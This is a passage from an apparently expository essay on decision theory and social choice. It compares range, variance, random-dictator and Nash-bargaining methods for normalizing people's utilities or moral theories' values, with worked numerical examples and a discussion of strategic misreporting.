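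Dhillon and Mertens defend their condition by considering the set of expected utility combinations that the planner can bring about. Adding a redundant option leaves that set unchanged, so if the planner cares about nothing else, her choice between K and L shouldn't change either. This is persuasive for a single decision in which K and L are both available. It is weaker when the planner fixes one scale for many decisions, because N might be available when K and L aren't. N is then a real alternative to M, and Eve's and Finn's feelings about it matter. The voting argument for variance averages over such decisions, so someone who accepts it has a reason to count N when N can be available without K or L.

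### Corrections and extensions

Dhillon published a different axiomatization of relative utilitarianism in 1998, a year before the joint paper. In *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, Börgers and Choo found errors in both the statement and the proof of its main result, and they don't know whether the result can be repaired. Karni and Weymark still listed the question as open in 2024. Börgers and Choo also found a false remark in the 1999 joint paper, that the monotonicity condition implies separability, which an example two pages later disproves. They do not dispute that paper's theorem.

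Their own theorem has limits too. It requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes cases where two people have identical preferences. They also present it as a description of how a planner might choose, without recommending that method.

Other work lets people disagree about probabilities. According to Brandl, Sprumont (2019), in *Relative utilitarianism under uncertainty*, computes each person's expected utility from her own beliefs and adds up the results. Brandl instead uses the average of everyone's beliefs. In one of Brandl's examples, the two methods choose differently. Two people take opposite sides of a bet, and each is 90% sure of winning. Each values winning at 1 and losing at 0. The alternative is a certain outcome worth 0.9 to one and 0.8 to the other. By their own beliefs, the bet scores 1.8 and the certain outcome 1.7, so the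 bet is chosen. With averaged beliefs, each has an even chance of winning, so the bet scores only 1.0 and the certain outcome is chosen. Range normalization needs no probabilities to set the scale, but a planner who faces uncertainty still has to decide whose beliefs to use in applying it.

Karni and Weymark avoid conditions that compare different sets of preferences. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's: society should be indifferent between two lotteries if two people disagree about them with equal strength and nobody else cares. Relative utilitarianism follows if we measure strength of preference on the 0-to-1 scale. The same proof would give variance normalization if we measured strength in standard deviations, so the result depends on the choice of scale. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment and connect it with the economist Lionel Robbins's principle that we should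 treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, whether or not they are.

### Range still needs a list

A person's best and worst options depend on which options are being considered. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth, who has a fatal illness, dies. Under option *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured.

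If only *x* and *y* are on the list, each of the four healthy children has a utility of 1 for *x* and 0 for *y*, so *x* wins by four to one. The extra toy counts as much for each of them as survival does for the fifth child. Adding four options, in each of which a different healthy child dies, makes death the worst option for every child, even though the added options aren't available. If the extra toy is worth a fraction *e* of each child's range, *x* now scores 4 and *y* scores 5 − 5*e*, so *y* wins whenever *e* is below 1/5.

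Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems that support different lists of options. If society's ranking may depend on which options are available but must ignore preferences about unavailable ones, the list is the set of available options. If the ranking may consider preferences about unavailable options but must not depend on which options are available, the list contains every possible option. The kindergarten example is a strong reason for the longer list, though the axioms allow either.

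They also criticize Sprumont for letting the planner specify a "relevant" set of options, because a planner who could pick that set freely could justify nearly any decision. Their own axioms determine which list of options to use, but the second theorem takes the set of possible options as given, so someone still has to decide which options are possible.

The independence condition doesn't settle whether S belongs on the list. S is not redundant in Ana and Ben's case, since no lottery over P, Q and R is as bad for Ben. Ben's weight therefore still depends on whether S is listed, about as heavily as it does under variance normalization. A reference distribution can at least give S a small probability, whereas range normalization counts an option either fully or not at all.

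### Lockhart's principle and Hausman's claim

In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories, calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any given situation, every theory's most right action counts as equally right, and every theory's least right action counts as equally right. If all the actions are equally right according to a theory, they all count as maximally right.

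Lockhart's principle normalizes within each situation, which causes trouble when there are only two options. Every theory that isn't indifferent then assigns 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the result is a vote weighted by credence, however much more is at stake according to one theory than another. Suppose a person finds three theories equally likely. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. If she is offered the options in pairs, the principle implies that she should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two votes to one.

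*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every within-situation method, including variance normalization, can produce such cycles. The paper also objects that these methods can't represent one decision as more important than another. Whether to tell a lie might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, but a scale that is reset for each decision can't represent that difference. Both objections are good reasons to fix the scale once for all decisions, but neither favours variance over range.

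In 1995, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if utility is just a numerical representation of the strength of someone's preferences, range normalization (the zero-one rule) is the only way to compare it between people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that this is clearly false, because variance and the other statistics also allow comparisons.

Range is not the only possible scale, even among those that don't require probabilities. A defender of Hausman might reject variance because it requires probabilities, which are no part of a person's preferences. But the gap between someone's best and second-best options doesn't require them either, and a planner could equalize that gap instead. This would be a poor choice, since a redundant option just below the best would shrink the gap to almost nothing. Börgers and Choo's argument does support a more modest claim, that range is the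 only scale that sets a person's weight from her own preferences alone and disregards redundant options.

### Scales with one end at the mean

Some alternatives keep one end of the range and replace the other with the mean. Sen and Sepielli each raised one without recommending it. Sen suggested in 1970 that one could set each person's worst option at 0 and make all her utilities add up to 1. If everyone has the same number of options, this is the same as equalizing the gap between the mean and the worst. Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the gap between the mean and the best.

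Sepielli's scale, which equalizes the gap between each person's maximum and mean utility, has a natural interpretation. A person can expect her mean utility if she picks an option at random and gets her maximum if she picks freely, so the gap is what being able to choose is worth to her. Equalizing the gap makes that worth the same for everyone.

One problem with Sepielli's and Sen's scales is that they give different weights to preferences that are mirror images of each other. Suppose there are ten options. Gia rates one of them at 10 and the other nine at 0, while Hal rates that same option at 0 and the other nine at 10. Her mean is 1 and his is 9. Sepielli's scale uses the gap between the mean and the maximum, which is 9 for Gia and 1 for Hal, so Hal gets nine times her weight and blocks the option she wants. Sen's scale uses the gap between the mean and the minimum, which is 1 for Gia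 and 9 for Hal, so Gia gets her option. Normalizing by range or variance gives them equal weight, because both have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

A defender of Sepielli's scale could say that Hal would be nearly content with a random choice, so he needs more weight to gain as much from the joint decision as Gia. But this makes a wish to avoid one thing count nine times as much as a wish to obtain one thing, and nothing in either person's preferences explains why. The scale also shares the weaknesses of variance, because it uses a mean, which requires probabilities and changes when redundant options are added if the planner gives all listed options the same probability.

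Another test of the scales combines two unrelated decisions into one. Suppose each person's utility for a pair of choices is the sum of their utilities for each choice, and the planner treats every pair as equally probable. If people have equal weight in each decision separately, they should presumably have equal weight in the combined decision.

| What the scale equalizes | Same weight for mirror-image preferences | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by redundant options | Equality survives combining decisions |
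|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean to maximum | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean to minimum | no | no | no | yes |
| Pairwise difference | yes | no | no | no |
| Variance | yes | no | no | yes |

(All the entries assume equal probability for every option on the list.)

Variance normalization passes the last test because the variances of independent decisions add up, but it fails a stricter version. Suppose Ana's standard deviations in the two decisions are 1 and 3, while Ben's are both 2. Each person's total is 4, but in the combined decision Ana's standard deviation is 3.16 and Ben's is 2.83. Ana therefore gets less weight, in effect because she cares mostly about one of the decisions. Ranges, unlike standard deviations, do add up, and so do the gaps between the mean and either end of the range.

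Range is the only scale in the table that passes every test. But three of the four columns concern what happens when someone combines or adds options without changing anything of substance. They don't test whether a person's best and worst options are enough to measure how much that person cares about the options in between.

### Letting a random dictator set the zero

A different way to avoid probabilities over options is to take them from the people themselves. Imagine that the planner draws one person at random and lets her choose for everyone. Each person has some expected utility from this procedure, known as random dictatorship. The planner sets that at 0 and her best option at 1:

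(*u*(*x*) − E[*u* under the random dictator]) / (max *u* − E[*u* under the random dictator]).

For Ana and Ben, the random dictator picks P half the time and Q half the time. Each of them expects 3 and could get 6, so their gaps are equal, Ben's weight is 1.00, and R wins. S makes no difference, whether or not it is on the list, because neither of them would pick it. Nobody has to decide how probable it is or whether it counts as possible. Duplicates and other redundant options make no difference either, apart from ties. (If a person has several favourites that others don't value equally, the planner needs a rule for which of them she would pick.)

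This method gives up separability, because each person's weight now depends on what other people want, and this favours large groups. Suppose nine people want X and one wants Y, and each of the ten values their own favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0. The random dictator picks X nine times out of ten. The nine each expect 0.9 and can gain only 0.1 more, while the tenth person expects 0.1 and can gain 0.9. Dividing by these possible gains gives each of the nine a weight nine times as large as the tenth person's, so together they outweigh her by 81 to 1.

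The random-dictator scale can eliminate a sensible compromise. Suppose option X is worth 1 to each of nine people and 0 to a tenth, while option Z is worth 0.9 to each of the nine and 0.95 to the tenth. Z wins under range normalization, by 9.05 to 9, but X wins on the random-dictator scale, by 90 to about 82.

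## The case against any scale built from statistics

Scales based on range, variance or similar statistics all set a person's weight by the shape of her utility function. Critics object to this whichever statistic the planner picks. Some argue that there is no reason to prefer one statistic over another. Others argue that rescaling hides how much people have at stake, that it can leave someone worse off than she would be with no agreement, or that it rewards lying.

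### Any exchange rate to order

Sen and Sepielli complain that there is no more reason to equalize one statistic than another, and a failed search for such a reason gives them some support. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes its author's search, with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, for a principled way to normalize utility functions one at a time. The author concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no normalization clearly stood out. A companion post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, lists several methods that all satisfy the same four axioms. One fixes each person's maximum and minimum, and another fixes her maximum and mean. Only further tests, such as indifference to duplicate options, distinguish them.

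The choice is also much wider than a handful of named methods, because every number *k* that is at least 1 gives a scale. The scale is found by raising each option's distance from a fixed utility to the power *k*, adding the results, and taking the *k*-th root, with the fixed utility chosen to make the answer as small as possible. With *k* = 1 the scale is the l1 distance from indifference, with *k* = 2 it is the Euclidean distance, and as *k* grows it approaches half the range.

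Consider again Carla, who rates one option out of thousands at 2, and Dev, who rates four of them at 1. Carla's weight per unit, relative to Dev's, is about

4^(1/*k*) / 2.

The exchange rate is 2 when *k* is 1, 1 when *k* is 2, 0.79 when *k* is 3, and close to 1/2 when *k* is very large. A planner can therefore obtain any exchange rate between 1/2 and 2 by choosing a suitable statistic.

The reply to Sen and Sepielli is that equal say does give a reason to prefer one statistic over others. If having a say means having an equal expected gain from a little extra weight, then *k* must be 2. But someone who accepts only that influence should be equal in some sense can still choose among several values of *k*. There are also practical grounds for ruling out some methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports Sepielli's point that a theory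 such as classical utilitarianism has no best possible option, so nobody can equalize its range over all possible options. Variance normalization works for at least some theories of this kind.

Choosing a statistic would still leave open which distribution to compute it over. The same encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that there is any "principled, non-arbitrary basis for choosing such a measure" over the infinitely many possible options. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) cites Marcus Pivato's similar objection that MacAskill and his co-authors neither motivate nor justify the measure they use.

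For Ana and Ben, this second kind of arbitrariness is by far the more serious. Whether their utilities are scaled by range, standard deviation, pairwise difference or distance from the median, P wins when S is on the list and R wins when it isn't, so the outcome here depends on the choice of distribution and not on the choice of statistic. Equal say gives some guidance on the distribution through the voting argument, which weights options by availability, but only for someone who accepts that argument's assumptions about ignorance.

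### When someone really has more at stake

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money to whoever has the strongest moral claim. On an impartial view, giving it to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to close family scores 10. On a family-centred view, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The winner has credence 0.4 in the impartial view and 0.6 in the family-centred view.

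If the two views share a unit, the charity's expected score is 424 and the family's is 40. Suppose the winner instead normalizes within the situation, by range or by variance. With only two options, this makes the impartial view's gap of 990 points equal to the other view's gap of 20, so the choice depends only on the credences and the family gets the money.

Sensitivity to stakes can also let one far-fetched theory dominate a decision, as with the person who could almost never lie. Makins calls sensitivity to stakes and this kind of domination "two sides of the same coin". Rescaling protects that person only by removing the sensitivity that the lottery winner needs.

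A scale built from statistics misses differences in how strongly people feel. Suppose Ben has a twin who ranks all lotteries exactly as he does but feels everything ten times as strongly. Their utility functions are the same up to a unit, so the data don't contain the difference between them, and every statistical method gives them the same weight.

Defenders can reply that the objection assumes what it needs to prove, because saying that the impartial view has more at stake already requires a unit that both views share. Gustafsson makes this point against appeals to different stakes under moral uncertainty. He likens moral theories to national currencies, which can be compared without an international currency but not without exchange rates, and he argues that being unsure between two theories doesn't commit anyone to a particular rate.

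*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of two theories, one on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory includes a rate for trading happiness against virtue, because each assigns no value to one of the two.

Whether rescaling erases anything therefore depends on what the planner wants a scale for. She may want to measure how people's utilities truly compare, to weigh people fairly however their utilities compare, or to adopt a convention where no true comparison exists.

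The objection succeeds if variance normalization is meant to report how strong people's preferences truly are, as the twins already show. Ben's case also shows this. Adding S to the list cuts his weight from 1.02 to 0.105. If the weights reported facts, his preference for Q over P would become about ten times weaker when S is added, but he cares about Q and P as much as before.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leads to the same conclusion for moral theories. Total utilitarianism values only welfare, while a pluralist theory also values beauty. Someone torn between them may be certain that welfare is valuable and unsure only about beauty, so it is natural to treat a unit of welfare as equally valuable on both theories. Suppose that, across the reference distribution, welfare and beauty vary independently and each contributes a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation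 is then 1 for the utilitarian function and 1.41 for the pluralist one. Variance normalization divides each function by its standard deviation, so a unit of welfare counts for 1 if utilitarianism is true but only 0.71 if pluralism is true. Adding beauty to the theory has reduced the weight given to welfare, which contradicts the one comparison the person was sure of.

A true comparison has to come from something other than statistics, and the available sources cover only some cases. Shared values like welfare provide a common unit for theories that overlap, but according to the encyclopedia, they offer no obvious help with comparing utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Another proposal is that all theories assign values on one universal scale, though it isn't clear that rival theories do use the same one. Makins suggests asking how much the decision-maker would want each option if a given theory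 were true. All the numbers then describe one person's psychology, which makes them easier to compare, but this doesn't help a planner compare the utilities of two different people, Ana and Ben.

One can still use a statistical scale to treat people fairly regardless of how strong their preferences really are, but this is a moral position that needs its own defence. Elections already give one ballot each to a voter with a mild preference and a voter whose livelihood depends on the result. People accept this partly because they distrust anyone who claims to measure how much others care.

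Less is lost if the planner sets one scale for many decisions instead of a new one for each, much as the longer list of options helped the sick child in the kindergarten example. Such a scale removes only the differences in how much people care overall, which are the hardest differences to establish. Where they are well established, though, someone who still insists on equal say has to explain why the planner should ignore them.

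A scale built from statistics can also serve as a convention for cases where no true comparison exists. The stakes objection doesn't apply to this aim, because there is no true difference in stakes for the scale to erase. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord fall back on roughly this position when they limit their claim to theories that can't be compared.

One remaining difficulty is that the decision-maker may have settled judgments of her own. In Makins's example, someone thinks that eating meat is probably fine but might be gravely wrong. Suppose she is indifferent between meat and vegetables when she puts the chance of grave wrong at 10%. The loss from eating meat if it is wrong must then count for nine times the gain if it is fine, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. If she normalizes over those two meals alone, the scale makes her indifferent at 50% instead. Her own judgment is better evidence of what she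 should do than a convention that ignores it, so the convention is useful only when she has no such judgment.

The other difficulty is that comparisons can be partial. A planner may know that Ben's preferences matter neither vastly more nor vastly less than Ana's without knowing an exact exchange rate. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* shows how to represent this with a set of rates, and considers a rule that permits any option that is best under at least one of them. If the rates for Ana and Ben run from 0.8 to 1.2, the rule permits only R, and the planner needs no statistic. If they run from 0.5 to 2, it permits P, R and Q but not S, and she then needs a convention to choose among the three.

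The same work warns against inventing numbers for theories that only rank options, because this gives them "unjustified commitments". A version of that warning applies to statistical methods, which always produce an exact weight, even when the facts support only a range.

### A compromise that leaves someone worse off

So far the parties have had to accept the planner's scale. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who can refuse. They live in distant parts of a large universe and can't communicate, but they reason so similarly that each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the others will probably cooperate too. Caspar Oesterheld had earlier proposed that they all maximize a sum of variance-normalized utilities.

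Treutlein accepts part of this. He proves that, under certain conditions, such agents can avoid wasting opportunities only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. He doesn't accept that variance should set the weights, because he thinks a compromise has to leave everyone better off than they would be without it. His counterexample has two players with two actions each:

| Joint action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
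|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁, a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁, b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a compromise, Player 1 chooses a₁ and Player 2 chooses a₂, since each does better that way whatever the other does, and both get 0. To normalize, Treutlein assumes a uniform distribution over actions, so each of the four rows has a probability of 1/4. The means are −2 and 1, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 10 for each player. Treutlein calls this sum the variance and divides by it. The usual method would divide by the square root of the usual variance, 2.5, but the players get equal weights either way. The best joint action is then b₁ with a₂, which leaves Player 1 with −1 instead of 0.

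Range and every other statistic discussed so far share this problem with variance. Both players' deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 1 and 2 in some order, so with equal probabilities, all of these statistics give the players equal weight.

The uniform distribution isn't to blame either. For the players to stay at a₁ and a₂, Player 2's relative weight would have to be below 1/3, which means that Player 2's variance would have to be more than nine times Player 1's. Let *A* be 1 if Player 1 chooses b₁ and 0 otherwise, and let *B* be 1 if Player 2 chooses b₂ and 0 otherwise. Player 1's utility is then −*A* − 3*B*, and Player 2's is 3*A* − *B*. Working out the variances gives

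9·Var(Player 1) − Var(Player 2) = 80·Var(*B*) + 60·Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance of two quantities that are each 0 or 1 is at least −Var(*B*), so the right-hand side is at least 20·Var(*B*). Whatever probabilities one chooses, b₁ with a₂ beats the starting point, or ties with it if b₂ has probability zero.

The example is also less telling because Player 1 already has its best possible result without an agreement, so it would not accept any deal. Treutlein's own bargaining model excludes such cases by assuming that some outcome makes everyone better off.

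Suppose that if Ana and Ben can't agree, they toss a coin between their favourites, P and Q, so that each expects 3. If all four plans are given equal probability, variance normalization selects P, which leaves Ben with 0, worse off than with the coin toss. Yet a lottery with a 90% chance of R and a 10% chance of Q would give Ana an expected 3.6 and Ben 3.3, making both better off than with the coin toss.

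Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the no-agreement outcome. It needs no common unit, because doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. For Ana and Ben it gives R with probability 7/8 and Q with probability 1/8, which is worth 3.5 to her and 3.375 to him. This lottery also maximizes the weighted sum in which Ben's weight is 4/3, so *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes the Nash solution as a collective normalization, in which each person's weight depends on everyone's utilities.

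The solution requires a default, and the result can depend heavily on it. If S happens when they fail to agree, Ana's default is 0 and Ben's is −54. The product of their gains is 6 × 54 = 324 for P and 4 × 57 = 228 for R, and no lottery has a higher product than P. Ben now loses his influence in bargaining because he dreads S, as he did under variance normalization. Treutlein leaves open how to choose the default for agents who never bargain. He also shows that some of the players can sometimes do better by leaving a Nash compromise. He doesn't investigate when variance normalization would benefit everyone, though he suspects that any method that starts from a scale, instead of picking an outcome directly, may have problems.

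The strength of the objection depends on whether people can refuse to cooperate. It is close to decisive for agents who cooperate only if they expect to gain. It is weaker for a planner who acts for a whole population, because she isn't offering a contract and may have good reason to make some people worse off than they would otherwise be. A rule that nobody may lose protects the existing arrangement even if it is unfair.

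She could also combine the two ideas by discarding any lottery that gives someone less than the default and then maximizing the normalized sum. If the default is the coin toss, this selects R even when Ben's weight is 0.105. He gets exactly 3, so the whole gain goes to Ana.

At least someone gains in these cases, but Gustafsson describes one in which normalization is worse according to every party. A person is evenly split between two moral theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them, say to 0.6. If the argument favours the first theory, she will choose between a risky option, which that theory values at 5 and the other at 1, and a safe option, which both value at 4. If it favours the second, she will face the same choice with the theories' values swapped.

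Each choice has only two options, so under both range and variance normalization she follows the theory she finds more credible, and she takes the risky option either way. If the first theory is true, the chance that the argument favours it is 0.6, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's standards. Always playing safe would be worth 4. The same holds if the second theory is true.

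Fixing one scale for both choices solves the problem, because by symmetry a gain on one theory then offsets an equal loss on the other, and the safe option wins. Gustafsson objects that the agent's decision would then depend on options she can no longer reach. This is a real drawback for an individual who wants to act on her present evidence. But a group that has agreed on weights in advance has an ordinary reason to keep to them, so for groups the objection counts mainly against scales that reset with every decision.

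### Concealing what one fears

People who know how the planner sets their weights can try to change those weights by misreporting their utilities. Ben gained earlier by reporting S as 3 instead of −54. When all four plans have equal probability, he can also gain by the cruder lie of reporting S as 0, which amounts to claiming that S is no worse for him than P.

| Ben's report for S | Standard deviation | Weight | Winner | True value to Ben |
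|---|---|---|---|---|
| −54 | 24.77 | 0.105 | P | 0 |
| 0 | 2.49 | 1.04 | R | 3 |

He gains by concealing his fear of S, because that fear reduces his influence over the other three plans and gives him only a strong objection to a plan that nobody was going to choose. His lie doesn't need to be precise, since any figure from about −4.5 up to 7 makes R win.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that variance normalization rewards honesty. That result depends on a match between two distributions, the reference distribution *p* and the distribution *q* of options that are actually in contention. If they differ, the best report *v* has distances from its own mean proportional to

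[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · (*u*(*x*) − μ),

where *u* is the person's true utility and μ is its mean under *q*. She should exaggerate her feelings about options that are in contention more often than the planner assumes, and play down her feelings about the others. If *q* and *p* are the same, the ratio is always 1 and honesty is best. For Ben, *q* gives S no probability and treats P, Q and R equally, so his best report puts S exactly at the average of the other three, which is 3.

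The lie is risky if Ben is wrong about what others want. Suppose two more people join, each of whom rates S at 10, P at 2, and Q and R at 0. If we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation and add them up, Ben's honest report gives P 3.28 and S 2.67, so P wins. If he reports S as 0, S rises to 4.85 and wins, which is the outcome he dreads. So misreporting helps only people who are well informed about everyone else's preferences, which is more likely in a committee than in a large population.

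Other scales have the same problem. Under range normalization, the same lie cuts Ben's range from 60 to 6 and raises his weight from 0.1 to 1, so R replaces P again. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization is immune to lying if it always respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one person a dictator. Methods that use only rankings would block this lie, since Ben ranks S last however much he hates it, but they are vulnerable to other lies.

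A planner might try to check people's reports. Ben's report for S implies that he is indifferent between S and P, so she could announce a small chance *c* of taking him at his word and tossing a coin between them. He would risk S only if he had lied, since an honest Ben would simply get P. Lying is worth 3(1 − *c*) − 27*c* to him, which is positive as long as *c* is below 1/10. To deter him, she would have to be willing to check at least one time in ten and to impose S in half of those cases. If S is a catastrophe, no decent planner would make that threat, and Ben would have no reason to believe it.

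Inferring utilities from past behaviour is safer, because faking one's behaviour for years is hard. But people rarely face the outcomes they fear most, so there is least evidence about the utilities that most affect their weights. Where reports can't be checked, the planner's best defence is probably to give little probability to options that have no chance of being chosen. If the reference distribution leaves out S altogether, R wins on Ben's honest report, so he no longer needs to lie.

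None of this applies to moral theories, which can't misreport anything. But a person who wants a particular answer can still misdescribe a theory to herself.

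## How the distribution sets each person's weight

When there are only two options, the reference distribution has no effect on anyone's relative weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives an example in which two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. In the first group, 90% prefer A, and in the second, 70% prefer B. A has the higher total if every preference has a strength of one unit, but B does if the planner then triples the second group's utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey write that the choice of scale is "entirely at the discretion of the social planner".

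Variance normalization removes that discretion here. If A has probability *p*, a person whose utilities for A and B differ by *d* has a standard deviation of

|*d*|·√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The square root is the same for everyone, so dividing by the standard deviation makes all the gaps equal. A then wins by 60% to 40%, whatever *p* is, as long as both options have nonzero probability.

Adding a third option brings back much of the discretion. Suppose everyone in the first group rates option C five units below B, and everyone in the second group rates it equal to B. C can't win, because B is at least as good for everybody. But if A, B and C have equal probability, the standard deviations are 2.62 for people in the first group who prefer A, 2.16 for those in the first group who prefer B, and 0.47 for everyone in the second group. The second group's preferences between A and B now count about five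 times as much as the first group's, and B wins.

### Variance as a sum over pairs

To see how much influence the distribution has in general, it helps to write variance in terms of pairs of options. Recall from the voting argument that variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws from the reference distribution. Each pair of options can come up in two orders, which cancels the factor of one half, so

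σ² = Σ *p*(*x*)·*p*(*y*)·(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))²,

where the sum counts each pair once.

The voting theorem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses a similar sum, but the paper does not go on to compare two people's sums. That comparison takes only one more step. Let Δ(Ana) and Δ(Ben) be the gaps between *x* and *y* on each person's original scale. Ben's relative weight *w* is σ(Ana)/σ(Ben), so

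*w*² = Σ *p*(*x*)·*p*(*y*)·Δ(Ana)² / Σ *p*(*x*)·*p*(*y*)·Δ(Ben)².

This is a weighted average of the squared ratios (Δ(Ana)/Δ(Ben))². Each pair's share in the average is proportional to the probability of drawing that pair times the square of Ben's gap. The table shows the six pairs in the running example, with their shares when all four plans are equally likely.

| Pair | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Ratio | Share in the average |
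|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and R | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.1% |
| P and Q | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| P and R | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| P and S | 6 | 54 | 0.11 | 29.7% |
| R and S | 4 | 57 | 0.07 | 33.1% |
| Q and S | 0 | 60 | 0.00 | 36.7% |

Three of the six pairs include S, and they make up more than 99% of the average because Ben's gaps are so large in those pairs. The average of the squared ratios is 0.011, and its square root, 0.105, is Ben's weight.

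### Which weights are possible

Ben's weight is an average of the ratios in the table, so it must lie between the smallest, 0, and the largest, 4/3, whatever reference distribution the planner uses over these four plans.

Ben's weight can take any value between those limits. If all the probability is on Q and R, his weight is 4/3. If nearly all of it is on Q and S, his weight is close to 0. It can't be exactly 0, because with only Q and S Ana would be indifferent, so her utility function would have a standard deviation of zero, and normalizing it would mean dividing by zero. Ben's weight changes smoothly as the planner moves probability from one pair to the other.

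The same holds for any two people. If Ben is indifferent between two options and Ana isn't, the ratio for that pair is infinite and Ben's weight has no upper limit. If the ratio is the same for every pair, the distribution makes no difference. This happens when two people have either the same preferences over lotteries or exactly opposite ones.

The ratios are also the points where the planner's choice changes. For instance, the ratio for P and R is 2/3, and R overtakes P when Ben's weight passes that value. So for any two options on which Ana and Ben disagree, the planner can find a reference distribution that favours either one, unless the pair has the largest or smallest ratio of all.

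Q and R are such an exception, because no distribution over the four plans gives Ben a weight above 4/3. His favourite plan can tie with R but never beat it.

R can lose only if the reference distribution gives S some probability. If S has no probability, the remaining ratios run from 2/3 to 4/3, which is the range in which R wins. R then wins however the planner divides the probability among P, Q and R, or at worst ties if one of those three also has no probability.

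Range normalization gives Ben a weight of 0.1, which also lies between the limits. Ana's range is at least as large as her gap between Ben's best and worst options, so the ratio of her range to his can't be below the smallest pairwise ratio, and a similar argument shows that it can't be above the largest. For any two people, a planner who is free to choose the reference distribution can therefore make variance normalization give the same weights as range normalization. For Ana and Ben, one such distribution gives S a probability of 29% and divides the rest equally among the other options.

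### How small a probability is small enough

Ben's dread of S will cause him to lose the decision unless S has a low probability in the reference distribution. In the next table, P, Q and R share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of S | Ana's standard deviation | Ben's standard deviation | Share of Ben's variance from pairs with S | Ben's weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
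| 25% | 2.60 | 24.77 | 99% | 0.105 | P |
| 10% | 2.57 | 17.26 | 98% | 0.15 | P |
| 1% | 2.50 | 6.17 | 85% | 0.41 | P |
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 3.04 | 35% | 0.82 | R |
| 0% | 2.49 | 2.45 | 0% | 1.02 | R |

Even when S has a probability of only 1%, it accounts for most of Ben's variance, and he gets his least favourite of the three serious plans. The winner changes from P to R when the probability of S falls below about 0.25%. Few people could say whether an outlandish option deserves a probability of 1% or 0.1%. A planner could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and in this example that error would change the winner.

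Ben's weight falls fastest when the probability of S is near zero. Raising that probability from zero to 0.01% cuts his weight by 2.6%. Raising the probability from 10% to 25% has a smaller effect per percentage point, because pairs with S already account for most of Ben's variance.

A simple rule gives the direction of the change. Suppose the planner moves a small probability *s* to option *x* and scales down all the other probabilities in proportion. A person's variance becomes

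(1 − *s*)·σ² + *s*(1 − *s*)·(*u*(*x*) − μ)².

When *s* is very small, this is larger than the original variance if *x* lies more than one standard deviation from her mean, and smaller if it lies less than one. The proportional change in Ben's weight is approximately

½·*s*·(*z*(Ana)² − *z*(Ben)²),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations between *x* and each person's mean. Ben therefore loses weight if *x* is further from his mean than from Ana's, counting in each person's own standard deviations. Under equal probability on P, Q and R, S is 23 standard deviations from Ben's mean and only 1.3 from Ana's.

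A person loses weight when the distribution puts more probability on options she feels unusually strongly about, and gains weight when it puts more on options she barely distinguishes. This is why adding the redundant plan N raised Finn's weight relative to Eve's.

A person's relative weight depends on how strongly she feels compared with the other person. If Ana also rated S at −54, both standard deviations would be about 25 when all four plans are equally probable. Ben's weight would be 1.01 and R would win. A catastrophe that everyone dreads to a similar degree barely changes relative weights, even if the reference distribution gives it a high probability.

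The rule has an awkward result for moral theories that sort options into two groups. *Statistical normalization methods* gives the example of a view on which violating rights is impermissible, everything else is permissible, and differences within each group are tiny. Let *d* be the gap between the two groups and *q* the total probability of the forbidden options. If we ignore the tiny differences, the standard deviation is

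*d*·√(*q*(1 − *q*)).

If half of all options violate rights, the gap between a forbidden and a permitted option is 2 standard deviations. If 1% do, the gap is about 10, and if one in a million does, it is about 1,000. The rarer violations are in the reference distribution, the more heavily each one counts against the other theories.

A defender could say that equal say requires this, because a theory on which very few choices matter should have a lot of influence over those few. But normalizing was partly meant to stop a theory with a tiny credence from determining what someone does. With an absolutist theory of this kind, variance normalization achieves that only if forbidden options are fairly common in the distribution.

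### Utilities built from features

Often a planner has no list of options with a utility for each. She has a few features, such as cost and safety, and a coefficient for how much each person cares about each one. If *x* is the list of an option's features and β the list of a person's coefficients, a linear utility function is

*u*(*x*) = β·*x* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + ...

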